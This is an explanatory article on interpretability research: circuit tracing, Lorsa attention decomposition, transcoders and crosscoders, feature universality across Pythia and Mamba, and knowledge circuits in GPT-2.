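In the next attention layer, a feature representing the state of six squares drew on this result and on earlier moves. The network records discs as "mine" and "theirs" rather than as black and white, so the labels swap with every move. One head apparently carried information from the player's own moves and another from the opponent's. In each of the three largest contributions, one head accounted for slightly more than 100 percent and the others for almost nothing.

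These circuits are cleaner than the network as a whole. The three contributors supplied only a small part of the feature's strength, and the rest came mostly from other features with the same or nearly the same meaning. About 1,000 features were active in the residual stream at each token, in a network with only 128 dimensions. He and colleagues say they picked representative cases with clean structures and don't claim to understand the network in general. The study does show that a researcher can follow a computation from one feature to the next without patching anything.

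### Linear graphs in GPT-2

Three months later, OpenMOSS replaced the approximate treatment of MLPs with transcoders and moved to a real language model, GPT-2 small. Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, trained dictionaries of 24,576 features each. With transcoders in place and the attention weights given, every active feature u has the strength

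a_u = ReLU(Σ_v k_vu a_v)

where v runs over the features that feed into u and k_vu is the weight of the connection. Ge and colleagues stress that this is exact. It is exact for the transcoders, which are themselves approximations of the MLPs, and the analysis drops the part of the activations that the dictionaries fail to reconstruct.

A model run produces a graph with thousands of such features, so the team needed an automatic way to prune it. The standard score for a feature's effect on an output t is its strength times the gradient:

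attr_v = a_v · ∂a_t/∂a_v

Earlier methods computed this for every feature and then deleted the features below a threshold, which can cut off a remaining feature from the output. Suppose a feature acts on the output only through 20 intermediate features, each of which passes on 0.05, and the threshold is 0.1. The feature scores 1 and stays, but all 20 intermediate features are deleted.

Ge and colleagues delete features during the backward pass instead. They start at the output and remove each weak feature as soon as the gradient reaches it, so no gradient passes through it to earlier features. In the example, the early feature then scores zero and is removed too. On 20 test prompts, this "hierarchical attribution" consistently recovered more of the output than the standard method with the same number of features. The scores of the features at the start of the pruned graph also add up to the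 output's value in that graph, so the researchers can tell how much a circuit accounts for without running the model again.

They examined three behaviours, the simplest of which is keeping track of brackets. In a text such as "0 0 [1 1 1 [2] 3] 4", a feature in the second attention layer is active on everything inside square brackets, and more strongly inside nested ones. An opening-bracket feature from the first MLP layer raises this feature's activation and a closing-bracket feature lowers it, mostly through a single attention head. At the token "3", after the inner bracket has closed, the opening brackets contribute 314 percent of the feature's final activation, and the closing bracket cancels most of that.

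The second behaviour is induction, in which a model that has read "A B" predicts B when A appears again. The test sentence contained the word "WebM" twice, which GPT-2 splits into "Web" and "M". At the second "Web", one feature raised the probability of "M". An "M" feature at the first "M" supplied 35 percent of that feature's strength, and seven related features supplied another 33 percent. The query-key formula explains why the attention head attended to the first "M". The pairs that contributed most combined a "Web" feature at the current token with a feature at the first "M" that meant "the previous token was Web". An attention head in an earlier layer helped produce this previous-token feature.

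The third example best shows the advantage of studying features rather than whole attention heads. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", GPT-2 predicts "Mary", and it does so equally well when the first two names are swapped. Earlier research on attention heads had treated the two sentences as the same task. Ge and colleagues found that both sentences use the same heads, so a head-level circuit diagram would look the same for both, but that they use different features. When Mary comes second, a feature marks "Mary" as the name after "and", and later heads respond to it. When Mary comes first, the model instead uses a feature for something like the main subject of the text.

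The team analysed particular sentences, so it doesn't know how widely each mechanism applies. The method also explains attention one head at a time, which is a more basic problem. This approach works if each head does one job, but in Othello-GPT the team had already found an attention feature that two heads produced together.

### Attention superposition and Lorsa

Just as a layer's neurons can share features, one attention head may do several unrelated jobs, and several heads may do one job together. Researchers call this attention superposition. Successor heads, a known example of the first kind, turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" and "1" into "2", but also help with acronyms, copying and comparing numbers. If a head does several jobs, the scores that explain one of them contain interference from the others, and a circuit diagram that includes the head is misleading.

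OpenMOSS's answer is low-rank sparse attention, or Lorsa, which He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, trained on Pythia-160M and Llama-3.1-8B. Lorsa replaces an attention layer with a much wider one that has thousands of heads. Each head reads one direction and writes one direction. At token i, a head computes a single number

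z_i = A_i1 (v · x₁) + A_i2 (v · x₂) + …

where v is the direction it reads and A_ij is its attention weight, computed from queries and keys in the usual way. A TopK rule then keeps only the heads with the largest z at that token. Its output is the sum of z_i o over those heads, where o is the direction that each one writes.

Training minimises the squared distance between this output and that of the original attention layer. Lorsa therefore relates to attention as a transcoder does to an MLP, with z corresponding to a feature's strength and o to a decoder column. Unlike a transcoder feature's strength, z depends on other tokens. The formula splits z into one contribution per token, so a researcher can immediately see which earlier tokens activated a head.

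In Pythia, about 6,000 Lorsa heads replace the 12 attention heads in each layer, with 64 active per token. In Llama, about 32,000 Lorsa heads replace the 32 in each layer, with 128 active per token. Each Lorsa layer has eight times as many parameters as the original attention layer.

The team could not make queries and keys one-dimensional as well, because the error rose sharply whenever they had fewer dimensions than in the original heads. Choosing which tokens to attend to seems to require more than one direction. Full-size queries and keys for 32,000 separate heads would take far too much computation, so groups of 64 heads in Pythia and 128 in Llama share one attention pattern. Each Lorsa head still has its own input and output. Lorsa's attention patterns also differ from the original ones, because training adjusts the original queries and keys. With this adjustment, Lorsa left 11.2 percent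 of the variance unexplained, compared with 12.4 percent when the researchers froze them.

Many of the Lorsa heads are narrower versions of known heads. Pythia's Lorsa layers contain separate induction heads that work only for the word "you", for surnames or for abbreviations, a successor head for numbers, and several "attention sinks", which attend to the first token and carry little information. The "you" head is split almost evenly between two of Pythia's original heads, so studying only one of them would show about half of the mechanism.

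The later conference version, He, Wang and colleagues (2026), adds "subtoken induction heads", which continue a repeated word even when it is split into tokens differently the second time. In an example from Papernotes, a site that summarises research papers, the name "Marion" appears early in a text as one token, and the head predicts "arion" after a later "M". An ordinary induction head could not do this because the token "M" had not occurred before.

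The team found heads for arithmetic in Llama. On the prompt "36+62=", three heads in one layer fetch the first number. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to last digits from 4 to 6, and the third to last digits from 6 to 8. Only 36 satisfies all three. Three more heads do the same for 62. One responds to numbers ending in 2, another to numbers from 55 to 99, and the third to numbers from 38 to 63.

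The decomposition is neat, but the heads look less elementary across other operations. The head that responds in addition to a second number ending in 2 responds only to 2 and 12 in multiplication. In subtraction, its response depends on the last digit of the smaller number, whether that number comes first or second. These behaviors are easy to describe individually but hardly amount to a single concept.

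To compare Lorsa heads with SAE features, the team had GPT-4o explain 100 of each per layer of Pythia and then predict their behaviour from the explanations. One round used activation strengths and the other used the contributions of earlier tokens. Across the resulting 24 comparisons over 12 layers, Lorsa scored significantly higher in six and lower in three, with no significant difference in the other 15. At a 5 percent significance level, about one of the 24 should be significant by chance, so the result supports the team's claim of parity but no stronger claim. GPT-4o also saw mainly the strongest activations, as in the Llama Scope evaluation, and the team did not test a randomized model for comparison. Scores fell in later layers for both methods.

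It is also unclear how common attention superposition is. He and colleagues write in the main text that about 25 percent of Lorsa heads spread over several original heads, but their appendix implies about half, with a quarter spread over two heads, an eighth over three, and an eighth over more than three. The 25 percent figure matches the share spread over three or more. Both figures depend on counting how many original heads it takes to reach 90 percent of a Lorsa head's output. With that cut-off, a Lorsa head with 85 percent of its output in one original head and 15 percent in another counts as spread.

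Anthropic tried a similar approach, described in its online research journal, Transformer Circuits Thread. Its researchers trained a wide "attention replacement layer" to imitate an ordinary attention layer, and some of the resulting heads were interpretable. Lorsa is the more developed version, but most of its heads never activated, and neither did most features in SAEs trained on attention outputs. The Lorsa team had searched for better training settings without success.

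### Why attention dictionaries had so many dead features

OpenMOSS identified the main cause in August 2025, and the project page for its software library, *Llamascopium*, summarises the cause and the remedy. An attention layer writes into a residual stream with thousands of dimensions, but its outputs vary almost entirely within a lower-dimensional subspace. Standard training still starts each feature in a random direction of the whole space.

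This does harm because a random direction lies partly outside the dimensions in which the activations vary. If they vary in only 50 of 100 dimensions, for example, a random direction of length 1 has, on average, half of its squared length outside those 50. When the SAE uses a feature with that direction, the outside part adds error without reconstructing anything. Features that happen to start in better directions take the top K places, and the rest receive few or no updates that could turn them in a useful direction.

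OpenMOSS's remedy, called active subspace initialization, is to find the subspace first and start all the features inside it. *Attention Layers Add Into Low-Dimensional Residual Subspaces* (2025) reports that this cut the share of dead features from 87 percent to below 1 percent in attention SAEs with a million features. The method adds little computation, and it avoids using most of the SAE's memory and computation on features that do nothing. The additional live features aren't necessarily meaningful, though, and many may be near-duplicates.

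Lorsa now uses the same trick. OpenMOSS's current guide, *Low-Rank Sparse Attention (Lorsa)*, recommends starting the directions that heads read and write inside the active subspace, and copying the queries and keys from the original layer. In the 2025 experiments, copying them made almost no difference to the error (11.2 percent unexplained variance, against 11.3 percent from a random start), so the subspace probably matters more.

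### What Anthropic's graphs left out

By then, Anthropic had published the method that most circuit tracing now follows. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) presents "attribution graphs" for an 18-layer language model. The graphs rely mainly on a cross-layer transcoder. Like an ordinary transcoder, it reads the input of an MLP layer, but each feature can write to the output of that layer and of all later ones.

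The researchers first replace the MLPs with these transcoders. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism* distinguishes two versions of the resulting model. In a full replacement model, the transcoders' output replaces the MLPs' output, errors included. In a local replacement model, which is specific to one prompt, the researchers add error terms that correct the transcoders' output. The local version therefore gives exactly the same answer as the original model, but part of its computation is in error terms that nobody can interpret.

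Next, they fix the attention weights and the normalization factors (which rescale the residual stream before each layer) at the values they have on that prompt. The interactions between active features are then linear, much as in OpenMOSS's graphs for GPT-2. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which applies the method to a model that also reads images, writes the effect of a source s on a target t as

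A_s→t = a_s w_s→t

where a_s is the strength of the source. With ordinary transcoders, the weight w combines the source's decoder column, the fixed path through the layers in between, and the target's encoder row. The researchers draw an arrow for each effect and delete the weak ones. The graphs can still be very large. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) considers only the 7,500 most influential features for each prompt, partly to save memory.

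One measure of a graph's quality is the replacement score. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) defines it as the share of the input tokens' influence on the predicted token that never passes through an error term. With a score of 1, interpretable features would explain all of that influence, apart from attention.

Attention is a large exception. With the attention weights fixed, a graph can show that information moved from one word to another, but not why a head attended to the source word. For some behaviours, that reason is most of the explanation. In the "WebM" example, copying the "M" is trivial, and the interesting step is finding where to copy it from.

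### Complete replacement models

In February 2026, OpenMOSS combined transcoders and Lorsa in complete replacement models, which substitute a transcoder for every MLP layer and a Lorsa layer for every attention layer. It built them for Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from Alibaba. The release is called Llama Scope 2, although it no longer uses a Llama model, and Neuronpedia's *Qwen3-1.7B* page dates it to April 2026. In the version listed on Neuronpedia's *24-LLAMASCOPE-2-LORSA-16K-K64* page, each attention layer has 16,384 Lorsa heads, 64 of which are active at each token.

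*Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) describes the resulting graphs, which anyone can generate on Neuronpedia. Circles stand for transcoder features and triangles for Lorsa heads. A path can run from a transcoder feature at one token through a Lorsa head to a transcoder feature at another token. The arrows into a head follow from the formula for z, in which a feature at token j contributes the product of its strength, A_ij, and the dot product of its direction with v, the direction that the head reads.

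This still takes the attention weights as given. OpenMOSS explains them with query-key tracing, which goes back to the double sum in the Othello study. For each Lorsa head in a graph, Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* lists the pairs of features that contributed most to the attention score, one at the attending token and one at the token it attends to. It also lists "marginal" contributors, which are presumably single features with their effects summed over all partners. A pair can show a match, such as "Web" with "the previous token was Web", while a feature that attracts attention from everywhere, like the bracket features in GPT-2, will stand out as a marginal contributor.

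Lin and colleagues use the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which has become the standard demonstration of circuit tracing. To complete it with "Austin", a model can infer Texas from Dallas and then Austin from Texas. Information from the word "Dallas" has to reach the end of the prompt, where the model predicts the next word, and only attention can carry it there.

In a graph with transcoders alone, that transfer appears only as an arrow from a feature at "Dallas" to a feature at a later word, and several heads may contribute to it. The new graph shows Lorsa heads as separate steps, and a user can click on one to see which features drew its attention to "Dallas". If those features represent places or states, the head is plausibly using geographic information. If they only mark a capitalised word or a position in the sentence, the model found "Dallas" by a cruder method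 that might fail on a slightly different prompt.

Query-key tracing explains a token's score, but the attention that token receives also depends on the scores of all the others. If two earlier tokens each score 5, each gets half of the attention. If the second scores 9 instead, the first gets less than 2 percent, although its own score and the features behind it haven't changed. The Othello study had already noted this limitation, and splitting scores into pairs does not remove it. Qwen3 also normalizes queries and keys before comparing them, so a score is a sum over pairs only if one also holds the scaling factors fixed.

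The shared attention patterns could matter more. OpenMOSS's example settings for training Lorsa on Qwen3-1.7B have 65,536 heads but only 16 sets of queries and keys, so 4,096 heads share each pattern, 32 times as many as in the earlier Llama experiments. Heads that share a pattern also share its explanation. If the "you" head and a head for Russian words were in the same group, query-key tracing would return the same feature pairs for both at a given pair of tokens. The released layers may use a different ratio, but the guide presents using fewer patterns as a reasonable way to save parameters. With fewer patterns, each one is more like an ordinary attention head that has several functions.

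Anthropic has also worked on the gap in its own graphs. In a 2025 article in Transformer Circuits Thread, its researchers added query-key attributions and a way to calculate how much each attention head contributes to an arrow. They call this a significant qualitative improvement and report that it confirmed several hypotheses they previously couldn't test. Both groups can therefore explain why a head attends to particular tokens, but they use different units of explanation. Anthropic divides an arrow among the model's original heads, each of which may have several functions, while OpenMOSS first splits the heads into thousands of narrower ones. How much that helps depends on how common attention superposition is. The Lorsa experiments suggest that it affects between a quarter and a half of heads, based on a fairly arbitrary cut-off.

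The extra detail adds error. In a graph with transcoders only, the copying step of attention is exact because the original heads are still in place. A complete replacement model approximates that step too, in every layer. Lorsa's error of about 11 percent in the 2025 tests was for one layer at a time and on other models, so it is weak evidence of how well a whole chain of substitutes works in Qwen3. Lin and colleagues announced the graphs without a replacement score or any other measure of error. Comparing replacement scores on the same prompts with and without Lorsa would show how much of the explanation moves into error terms when sparse attention replaces the original heads.

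Other researchers try to avoid training replacement layers. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* introduces ACC++, a method that looks for the small subspaces of an activation that cause a head to attend to a particular token. It works on the original model in a single run, without patching. However, its signals don't come from a learned dictionary, so a researcher can't look them up among thousands of labelled features as with Llama Scope 2.

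## What did OpenMOSS find by comparing architectures and training stages?

OpenMOSS traced each of its circuits in a single fully trained network. If other networks do the same job differently, researchers have to start again with each new model. OpenMOSS examined this problem in two studies. One compared a transformer with a model that has no attention, and the other followed models through training.

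### Matching the features of a transformer and a Mamba model

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Universality*, compared Pythia-160M, a transformer, with Mamba-130M. Mamba is a state space model. A transformer looks back at all earlier tokens, but each Mamba layer keeps a running state of fixed size and updates it at every token:

h_i = F(c_i) h_{i−1} + G(c_i)

Here h_i is the state after token i and c_i is the layer's input at that token. F determines how much of the old state the layer keeps, and G determines what the layer adds. Before this step, a short convolution mixes each token with the three tokens before it, so c_i already contains some local context.

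Pythia and Mamba have the same tokenizer, number of dimensions (768) and training data (a text collection called the Pile). The team trained an SAE with 24,576 features on the residual stream after each of Pythia's 12 layers and Mamba's 24, using ReLU and an L1 penalty.

The directions of the features can't be compared across models, because each model has its own activation space. Their responses to the same text can. The team ran a million tokens through both models and looked for the best partner for each Pythia feature:

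ρ_i = max_j corr(v_i, w_j)

where v_i lists the strengths of Pythia feature i on all those tokens, w_j does the same for Mamba feature j, and j runs over all 589,824 features in Mamba's dictionaries. The average of ρ was 0.681.

With so many candidates, some will correlate by chance. The team therefore repeated the search with random SAEs of the same size and sparsity, and estimated that their average similarity would exceed 0.196 less than 1 percent of the time. To find out how high the similarity could be, the team also compared two Pythia models trained from different random seeds, which scored 0.725, and two sets of SAEs trained on the same Pythia model, which scored 0.806.

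These two ceilings make the result much more impressive. Even with the model held fixed, the average falls 0.194 short of a perfect 1. Retraining the model costs another 0.081, and changing the architecture only 0.044 more. For over 60 percent of Pythia's features, the best match in Mamba was within 0.05 of the best match in the second Pythia. The gap stayed small when the team varied the setup:

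| Setup | Pythia and Mamba | Two Pythia models | Two sets of SAEs, same Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main experiment | 0.681 | 0.725 | 0.806 |
| TopK SAEs | 0.643 | 0.680 | 0.726 |
| Twice as many features | 0.701 | 0.733 | 0.795 |
| Computer code as the text | 0.745 | 0.782 | 0.806 |
| Models with 2.8 billion parameters | 0.792 | 0.847 | 0.878 |

The features of a third architecture, RWKV, matched Pythia's less closely. The average was 0.61 when the team searched RWKV for matches to Pythia's features, and 0.49 in the other direction. In the October 2024 preprint, the team suggested that SAE training might be responsible but did not test this.

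Matching features tended to be at similar relative depths, so a feature in Pythia's layer 5 usually matched one around Mamba's layer 10. The best matches were mostly simple features that fire on one token, such as a punctuation mark or a word ending. More abstract features matched less well, perhaps because two features can share a theme but respond with different strengths to particular examples. For instance, one Pythia feature fires on kinds of intellectual works, and its match in Mamba fires on longer words related to books, videos and events.

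For this reason, the team could not identify any feature that only one architecture has. A low correlation might mean that the feature is missing or just that it is abstract. GPT-4o's complexity ratings supported the link between complexity and correlation, but they agreed only loosely with human ratings, explaining 29 percent of the variance in a check on 64 features.

### Could the data or the dictionaries explain the similarity?

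Both models were trained on the Pile, so the experiment shows that different architectures learn similar features from the same text, but not what they would learn from different text. Using computer code for the comparison doesn't answer that question, because the models' training data stayed the same.

It is also possible that SAEs find similar features in almost any network that reads text. Heap and colleagues found that SAEs trained on randomized transformers learn features for individual tokens. A token's feature in one model will correlate almost perfectly with the same token's feature in another. More than a quarter of Pythia's features had a match in Mamba with a correlation above 0.95, and many of these may be single-token features. The team's random baseline does not rule this out, because it randomized the SAE and not the model. Training SAEs on an untrained Mamba would show how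 much of the 0.681 depends on what Mamba learned.

A third objection is that different SAEs may not learn the same features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of TopK SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. They matched the features of the two SAEs one-to-one and counted a matched pair as shared if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 for both their encoder and decoder directions. On an MLP of Pythia-160M, 42 percent of the features were shared. With SAEs of 131,072 features on an MLP of Llama 3 8B, only 30 percent were.

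Some of the features without a counterpart were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its closest match in the other SAE responded to fragments of longer words. A single training run therefore misses meaningful features that another run would find. Llama Scope's wide dictionaries are the same size and use a variant of TopK, so many of their features might not reappear in a second run either.

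This is a serious problem for anyone who treats a dictionary as the list of concepts in a model. It matters less for the comparison with Mamba, because the 0.806 ceiling already includes the disagreement between seeds. The main experiment also used L1 SAEs, which Paulo and Belrose found to be more stable than TopK ones. OpenMOSS's ceiling fell to 0.726 with TopK, which fits that finding.

A larger study suggests that features that vary between runs are also less important. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. About 52 percent of the features reappeared in at least 95 percent of the other runs, and about 10 percent reappeared in at most 5 percent. Removing stable features harmed reconstruction and next-token prediction much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features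 were mostly about surface details such as word fragments. They also occupied much the same subspace in every run, as though each SAE used different axes for the same region.

Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. Few of those features were stable, although their labels could still score well. This is some evidence against the idea that SAEs find the same features in any network, but it comes from repeated runs on one model, not from matching features between two architectures.

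### Induction without attention

Similar features could still take part in different computations, so Wang and colleagues also compared circuits. They chose induction, in which a model that has seen "A B" predicts B when A appears again. OpenMOSS had already traced induction in GPT-2, where one attention head records at B that A came before it, and a later head uses that record to find B.

Mamba has no attention heads, so the team used path patching, a form of activation patching in which the change spreads only along selected paths. They patched in activations from sequences where another token had replaced B and measured the effect on B's score (logit). Only layer 17's state mattered much. Patching it just before the second A lowered B's score by 8 to 10 points, whether the two A's were 8 or 128 tokens apart. Patching any other layer's state lowered it by about 2 points at most.

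The team then found that the information enters that state at the token after B. Patching the input there lowered the score by 9 to 17 points, while patching it at A or B barely changed the score. The convolution window at that token still includes both A and B, so the model can write them into the state as a pair. When A appears again, the model can retrieve B from the state.

Wang and colleagues conclude that both models implement the same induction algorithm, apart from this one-token delay, which they call the "off-by-one" motif. They saw the same delay in a task about names but could not explain the delay. In principle, Mamba could write the pair as soon as it reads B.

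Later work confirms the role of the convolution but suggests that "the same algorithm" is too strong. Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, trained small networks to look up values in lists such as "A 2 C 3 F 9". Transformers stored each key's identity at its value and used it in a later layer. Mamba usually did the lookup in one layer, and in most Mamba networks the convolution carried the key's information to the next key, one token after the value. Mamba failed completely at this task without the convolution. On a harder task with nested structure, however, removing the convolution made Mamba learn a two-layer mechanism like the transformer's.

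Both architectures therefore link neighbouring tokens and look up the link later, but they divide the work differently. This difference may affect performance. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) reports that Mamba needs longer contexts than transformers before induction emerges.

### One dictionary for many checkpoints

For the second study, OpenMOSS needed to recognize the same feature at different stages of training. Separate SAEs for each stage would number their features differently. Because of the seed problem, a feature might also seem to appear or vanish only because one SAE happened not to learn it.

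A crosscoder avoids this by learning a single set of features for several sets of activations. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced it at Anthropic in a preliminary research note. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, applied it to checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. If x_t is the activation at checkpoint t for a given token, the crosscoder computes

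f = σ(Σ_t E_t x_t + b)

x̂_t = D_t f + c_t

Each checkpoint has its own encoder E_t and decoder D_t, but all of them share the list of feature strengths f. The function σ sets weak features to zero. Training minimizes

loss = Σ_t ‖x_t − x̂_t‖² + λ Σ_t Σ_i Ω(f_i ‖D_t,i‖)

where D_t,i is the direction of feature i at checkpoint t and Ω is a penalty that encourages sparsity. The team based Ω on the tanh function, which levels off at 1, so a very strong feature costs little more than a moderately strong one. It also charged extra for features that fire often.

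The length ‖D_t,i‖, called the decoder norm, shows when a feature exists. Suppose a feature for plural nouns has strength 2 on some token, but an early checkpoint does not represent plurals. If the feature's decoder norm at that checkpoint were 0.5, the feature would add a vector of length 2 × 0.5 = 1 that matches nothing in the activation. That would raise both the reconstruction error and the penalty, so training pushes the norm towards zero. At a later checkpoint that does represent plurals, the same vector would reduce the error, so the norm can grow.

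To check this reading, the team trained linear classifiers to predict from each checkpoint's activations whether a feature was active. The classifiers' error fell as the decoder norm rose, with an average correlation of −0.87. This check matters because decoder norms can be misleading. *fmxcoders* (Demou, Koromilas and colleagues, 2026) found that in crosscoders trained across layers, the norms were spread evenly over the layers even though only one or two layers drove each feature. OpenMOSS's classifiers use the activations directly, so their results are good evidence that its norms reflect real differences in the activations. However, the team ran this test only on a small crosscoder with 6,144 features.

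### When features appear

Ge and colleagues studied a middle layer of Pythia-160M, with up to 98,304 features, and one of Pythia-6.9B, with up to 32,768. They used 32 of the 154 public checkpoints, including all 20 from before training step 10,000 of 143,000.

Some features were present in the random starting weights, weakened around step 128, recovered, and then slowly faded. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000, less than 1 percent of the way through training. Around the same step, feature directions changed sharply, ending up nearly at right angles to their earlier directions, and after that they turned only gradually.

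Most of the features that emerged lasted for more than 60 percent of the checkpoints. This is a larger share of training than it seems, because 11 of the 32 checkpoints come from the first 512 steps. A feature that appeared at step 1,000 and survived to the end would be present at only 21 of the 32, or 66 percent.

In the larger model, features that respond to the previous token appeared between about steps 1,000 and 5,000. Induction features and features for broader contexts mostly appeared later, between steps 10,000 and 100,000. This order makes sense for induction, which relies on information about the previous token. Across 100 features that Claude Sonnet 4 rated for complexity, complexity only weakly predicted when a feature reached peak strength, with a correlation of 0.31 (about a tenth of the variation).

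*Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) supports the general order. It used crosscoders on pairs and triplets of checkpoints and found that features developed from detectors of particular tokens into more abstract ones, such as a detector of nouns derived from verbs. Because it appeared in the same month, it is hard to credit OpenMOSS alone with first applying crosscoders to training, although Ge and colleagues believed they were the first.

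Ge and colleagues propose that training has two phases. In the first, the model learns how often single tokens and pairs of tokens occur. Its loss quickly approaches the lowest value that such frequencies allow. In the second, it reduces the loss further by forming sparse features in superposition. They also measured how much of the activation space each feature has to itself:

dim_i = ‖D_i‖² / Σ_j (D̂_i · D_j)²

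where D̂_i is D_i scaled to length 1. A feature at right angles to all others scores 1, and two equally long features in opposite directions score ½ each. The total fell and then rose around the turning point, reaching about 70 percent of the available dimensions in the smaller model. The team's explanation is that the original features are squeezed together to make room for new ones.

The turning point is well supported, since it also appeared in two Pythia models with other seeds, in a GPT-2 model, with different text and with only 16 checkpoints. The claim that the model first learns statistics and then features is less secure, because measurements of its predictions depend on the readout, the matrix that turns the last layer's activation into a score for every token. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) adapted OpenMOSS's crosscoder to the readout's weights and found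 that the readout reorganizes between about steps 512 and 1,600 in Pythia. At step 1,000, Pythia-1B follows "The keys to the cabinet" with "is" rather than "are", but the finished model's readout scores "are" higher when applied to the same activation. Early in training, a model's activations may therefore contain information that its predictions don't yet reflect. The decoder norms come from a middle layer and don't have this problem.

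The apparent birth or death of a single feature can also be misleading. In one case, three crosscoder features responded to repeated text, each during a different period of training. They probably represented one concept whose pattern of activity changed slightly, and larger dictionaries split it into more features. Ge and colleagues found that such splitting was rare and mostly confined to features that fire often. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic similarly found in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that features exclusive to one of two models tend to fire often and have several meanings.

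### Linking features to behaviour

Ge and colleagues scored how much each feature matters for a task. The GPT-2 study had multiplied a feature's strength by its gradient. Ge and colleagues instead multiplied the change in strength between a correct sentence and an altered one by the gradient averaged over ten steps between the two. One task was to choose the right verb in sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are", where a singular noun separates the plural subject from its verb.

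Features for plural nouns appeared first. Features that mark phrases like "near the desk" or detect where they end appeared later, and three of these were each the largest contributor at different times. The model seems to have replaced parts of its method during training, even though the task stayed the same.

The team then ran two tests at each checkpoint, one removing the highest-ranked features and the other keeping only those features. On verb agreement, removing a few tens of features disrupted performance and keeping only a few tens largely restored it, while random features had far less effect. On identifying who receives an object ("John gave a drink to"), removing the top features also greatly reduced performance, but keeping only those features did not restore it. The team ranked features by comparing the recipient with the giver, so the ranking probably left out features that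 both answers need.

These interventions are much stronger evidence than two curves that rise at the same time, but they cover only one layer and simple tasks. The team repeated the verb test on other Pythia seeds and found similar patterns, but did not check whether a second crosscoder trained on the same checkpoints would find the same features.

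## What have other Chinese universities found with features and circuits?

University groups outside Fudan have mostly avoided the expense of training dictionaries. They usually study parts that every transformer has, such as neurons and attention heads, and test them by removing them or copying their activations from one model to another. A few have used SAEs, and one explains networks without looking at their internal activations.

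### How models recall facts

In *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers* (2024), Yao, Zhang and colleagues looked for whole circuits, rather than looking for single facts in a handful of MLP neurons as Dai and colleagues had before 2024. Yao and Zhang's team, from Zhejiang University and the National University of Singapore, worked mainly with GPT-2 medium and large, which have fewer than a billion parameters.

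They treat the model as a graph whose nodes are the token embeddings, the attention heads, the MLPs and the output. Each component reads the residual stream, so an edge connects it to nearly every earlier component. To test an edge, the researchers set the earlier component's contribution to zero in the later component's input only, and compute

S = log p(answer) − log p(answer without the edge)

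If removing an edge lowers the probability of the right answer from 50 to 49 percent, S is about 0.02 and the model can probably do without the edge. If the probability drops to 25 percent, S is about 0.7. The researchers delete every edge that scores below a threshold. The remaining edges form the "knowledge circuit" for one kind of fact, such as the official languages of countries.

They then ran each circuit alone on new facts of the same kind and counted how often the right answer was among the ten most likely tokens. Across 14 kinds of knowledge, the full GPT-2 medium succeeded on an average of 44 percent of the facts and the circuits on 47 percent, although they contained less than 10 percent of the model's graph. Random circuits of the same size always failed.

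The team suggests that the circuits sometimes beat the full model because other components add noise. But the whole improvement in the average comes from one kind of fact, the languages of countries, where the score rose from 16 to 75 percent. Without it, the full model averages 46 percent and the circuits 45. A circuit could also do well on languages by ranking ten common ones highly for every country, without recalling any particular fact. The random circuits don't rule this out, because they probably produce no list of languages either. On the inside colors of fruits, the score fell from 93 to 13 percent, so that circuit clearly missed most of the mechanism.

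The best-described circuit completes "The official language of France is". Yao and colleagues translated each component's output into the vocabulary items it promotes. One head in layer 14 attends to the word "language" and promotes language-related words. Another head in the same layer moves information from "France" to the end of the prompt, and its output already promotes "French". The MLP in layer 17 combines these contributions, after which "French" is the top prediction, and later heads strengthen it. The fact is therefore spread across several components, whereas the search for knowledge neurons had assumed that it was stored in one place.

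This helps explain why facts are hard to edit. Researchers can overwrite a fact by changing the weights of one MLP layer, but the model often fails to reason with the new fact. After an edit changed fashion designer Thierry Mugler's home country from France to China, the model answered "China" even when asked for that country's currency or capital. The attention head that had retrieved the answer to the second step in the original circuit now retrieved "China" instead. The edit had added a signal so strong that it overwhelmed the rest of the circuit.

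France and Mugler are single cases, and the model may reach other facts by other routes. Yao and colleagues have broader evidence about prompts that include worked examples. With these prompts, new heads join the circuit, and most of them attend to the examples. When the task was forming comparatives (such as "smaller" from "small"), removing these heads lowered the model's score from 62 to 33, while removing random heads lowered it only to 58. In all five tasks, removing the new heads lowered scores more than removing random ones.

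Other researchers have since put knowledge circuits to practical use. *Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky* (2025) uses them to study a type of hallucination. It also describes CaKE, an editing method that tries to build new reasoning paths around an edited fact, which the Mugler edit lacked.

### How circuits for new facts form

Yao and colleagues studied only facts that a model had already learned. *How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?* (Ou, Yao and colleagues, 2025) examines how a circuit forms. The team, from Zhejiang University, Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab and the National University of Singapore, continued training four small models on invented biographies, so the facts were new to the models. Each biography gave a birth date, city, university, subject of study and employer.

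At each checkpoint, the researchers scored every edge with the kind of averaged gradient that OpenMOSS later used for its crosscoder features. They kept the highest-scoring edges (8,000 in GPT-2 small and up to 50,000 in the larger models) and measured how concentrated the importance was:

H = −Σ P(e) log P(e)

P(e) is edge e's share of the total importance. This entropy would be 9.0 if all 8,000 edges were equally important, and 4.6 if 100 of them shared all the importance equally.

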